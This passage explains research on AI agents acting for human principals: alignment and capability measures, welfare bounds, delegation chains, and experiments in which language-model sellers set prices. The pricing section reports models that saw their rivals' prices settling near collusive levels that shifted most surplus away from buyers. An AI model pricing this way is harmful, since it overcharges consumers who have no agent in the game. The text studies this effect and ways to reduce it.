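| Coast | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Coast | Coast | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Both cars take the motorway, which gives the passengers a total of 5 out of a possible 10. The price of anarchy is therefore 2 for the passengers, compared with 4/3 for the cars. If the passengers chose the routes themselves, the game would have two equilibria, one for each way of splitting up, with totals of 10 and 6, both higher than the 5 they get by delegating.

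Sourbut and colleagues also distinguish between maximal and ideal welfare. Maximal welfare is the highest average payoff at any profile. Ideal welfare is the average if all players could have their favourite outcomes at once. For the cars, these are 4 and 6, because their interests conflict: each would like to have the motorway to itself. For the passengers, both are 5, because they have the same favourite outcome.

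The paper uses four measures, each between 0 and 1, to explain how well the principals do:

- *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. To calculate it in this example, subtract 3 from all payoffs and divide each player's results by the largest in absolute size. The largest remaining gap between car and passenger is 4/3 for the first pair and 1/3 for the second. Alignment is 1 minus half the gap, or 1/3 and 5/6.
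- *Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to its best reply.
- *Collective alignment* is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. It is 1/3 for the cars. The same calculation gives 0.625 for the passengers.
- *Collective capability* is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the optimum the agents can close by cooperating.

Cooperation between the agents doesn't ensure that the principals do well. Suppose the cars raise their own total from 6 to 7 by randomising independently. The passengers' total is then between 7.5 and 9.125 if the first car takes the coastal road at least half the time, but only between 5.5 and 5.66 if it nearly always takes the motorway.

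Even perfectly aligned agents may not maximise their principals' total welfare, because the agents' payoffs can be on different scales. Suppose two agents have exactly their principals' preferences, and the principals get 3 and 1 at one outcome and 1 and 2 at another. If the second agent's payoffs are on a scale 10 times as large, agents that maximise their own total will choose the second outcome, although the principals' total is higher at the first. Sourbut and colleagues prove that fully capable and aligned agents always reach an outcome where no principal can be made better off without making another worse off. But these agents are certain to maximise the principals' total only if all agents' payoffs are on the same scale relative to their principals'.

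The paper's main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below its maximum. If the agents' scales match in this way, the shortfall is at most

$$M + r\,\big[(w_0 - w_\varepsilon) + (1 - c)(w_* - w_0)\big].$$

*M* grows with the misalignment between agents and principals, and *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. $w_*$ is the agents' average payoff at the optimum, $w_0$ is their average payoff at their worst equilibrium, and $w_\varepsilon$ is their average payoff at the worst outcome that their individual mistakes allow. *c* is their collective capability. If the agents make no individual mistakes but can't cooperate at all, the bracketed term equals $w_* - w_0$. A separate result shows that the gap between ideal and maximal welfare shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

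High scores on some measures don't make up for low scores on others. In a prisoner's dilemma, perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can lose nearly the whole possible range of welfare. The same can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical. In another game, the only exact equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but small individual errors allow an outcome close to the worst possible.

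Sourbut and colleagues tested these results on random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, held the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. Further tests used games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The pattern remained, but the theoretical bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

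They also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because capability depends on outcomes that the agents may never produce. All these experiments used pure strategies and artificial payoffs, so they don't show how well aligned or cooperative real AI agents are.

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) considers chains of delegation, in which one agent passes a task on to another. The gap between the last agent's objective and the human's welfare is the sum of the gaps added at each step, so small errors can build up, although errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the model of *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), judging an agent's action requires knowing the user's preferences and the available alternatives, so a record of what the agent did isn't enough.

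### When sellers gain and buyers lose

A game may affect people who neither make a move nor have an agent acting for them. In the usual model of price competition, for example, only the sellers are players. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which language models set the prices.

In their simplest market, two sellers offer identical goods that cost 0.10 to produce. In each period, buyers purchase 1,000 units from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal, and are willing to pay up to 0.36 per unit. If sellers choose from a grid of 21 prices, a single period has three pure equilibria, in which both charge 0.100, 0.113 or 0.126:

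| Price charged by both | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 0.113 | 13 | 247 | 260 |
| 0.126 | 26 | 234 | 260 |
| 0.360 (not an equilibrium) | 260 | 0 | 260 |

If only the sellers count, the best equilibrium price is 0.126, the price of stability is 10 and the price of anarchy is infinite. If only the buyers count, the best equilibrium price is 0.100, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 1.11. If everyone counts equally, all three equilibria are optimal and both ratios are 1, because the price only moves money from buyers to sellers.

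Bichler and colleagues had copies of Gemini 3 Flash compete in this market. In one setup, the models set a price in every period after receiving the full recent history, including their rival's prices. Over five runs of 300 periods, the average price towards the end was 0.322. Sellers got 85 per cent of the surplus and buyers got 15 per cent. In two other setups, the models received only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods. In ten runs of each, the price ended up around 0.113 and buyers got 95 per cent of the surplus.

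An instruction to seek profit doesn't explain the difference, since the models that updated every 50 periods were also told to make long-run profit their top priority.

In a second market, the two sellers' goods differ, and high prices drive some buyers away. The total surplus then depends on the price:

| Outcome | Sellers | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-period equilibrium | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
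| Prices that maximise joint profit | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| Models that see full history and rival's prices | 67.4 | 33.7 | 101.1 |
| Models that see only summaries and update every 50 periods | 49.0 | 66.1 | 115.1 |

If welfare counts only the sellers, the one-period equilibrium is inefficient, with a ratio of 1.51, and the models with full information are almost perfectly efficient. Counting buyers as well reverses the order. Total welfare is then highest when prices equal costs, at about 117.6, and the ratio is 1.01 at the one-period equilibrium and 1.16 for the models with full information. A designer who tried to lower the sellers' price of anarchy would therefore help sellers overcharge.

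In this market, summarising the history shown to the models or hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the one-period equilibrium, based on five runs of each version. Doing both reduced it further. Asking the models for a probability distribution instead of a single price did not lower prices.

Hiding prices doesn't always protect buyers. In one run of the market with identical goods, a model that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and the average price ended up at 0.26. A single run shows only that this can happen.

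In theory, the repeated game has equilibria with high prices, though Bichler and colleagues don't claim that the high prices they observed are equilibria. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a long repeated game with no production costs and prices between 0 and 1. Its approximate equilibria can have any average price in that range. For example, all sellers can charge 1 until one of them charges less, and then all charge 0 forever. The best equilibrium for the sellers is therefore the worst for the buyers, and vice versa.

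Collina and colleagues also ask what happens if one of *N* sellers stops using an AI agent and follows a no-regret strategy instead. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average price falls to at most about (ln *N* + 1)/*N*, whatever the original equilibrium was. This limit is 0.33 with 10 sellers and 0.06 with 100. It assumes the remaining agents keep their original strategies. If they can adapt to which seller has switched, the price can stay high, however many sellers there are. If several sellers switch, the limit falls exponentially with the number that switch, regardless of what they earned before and how the remaining agents play.
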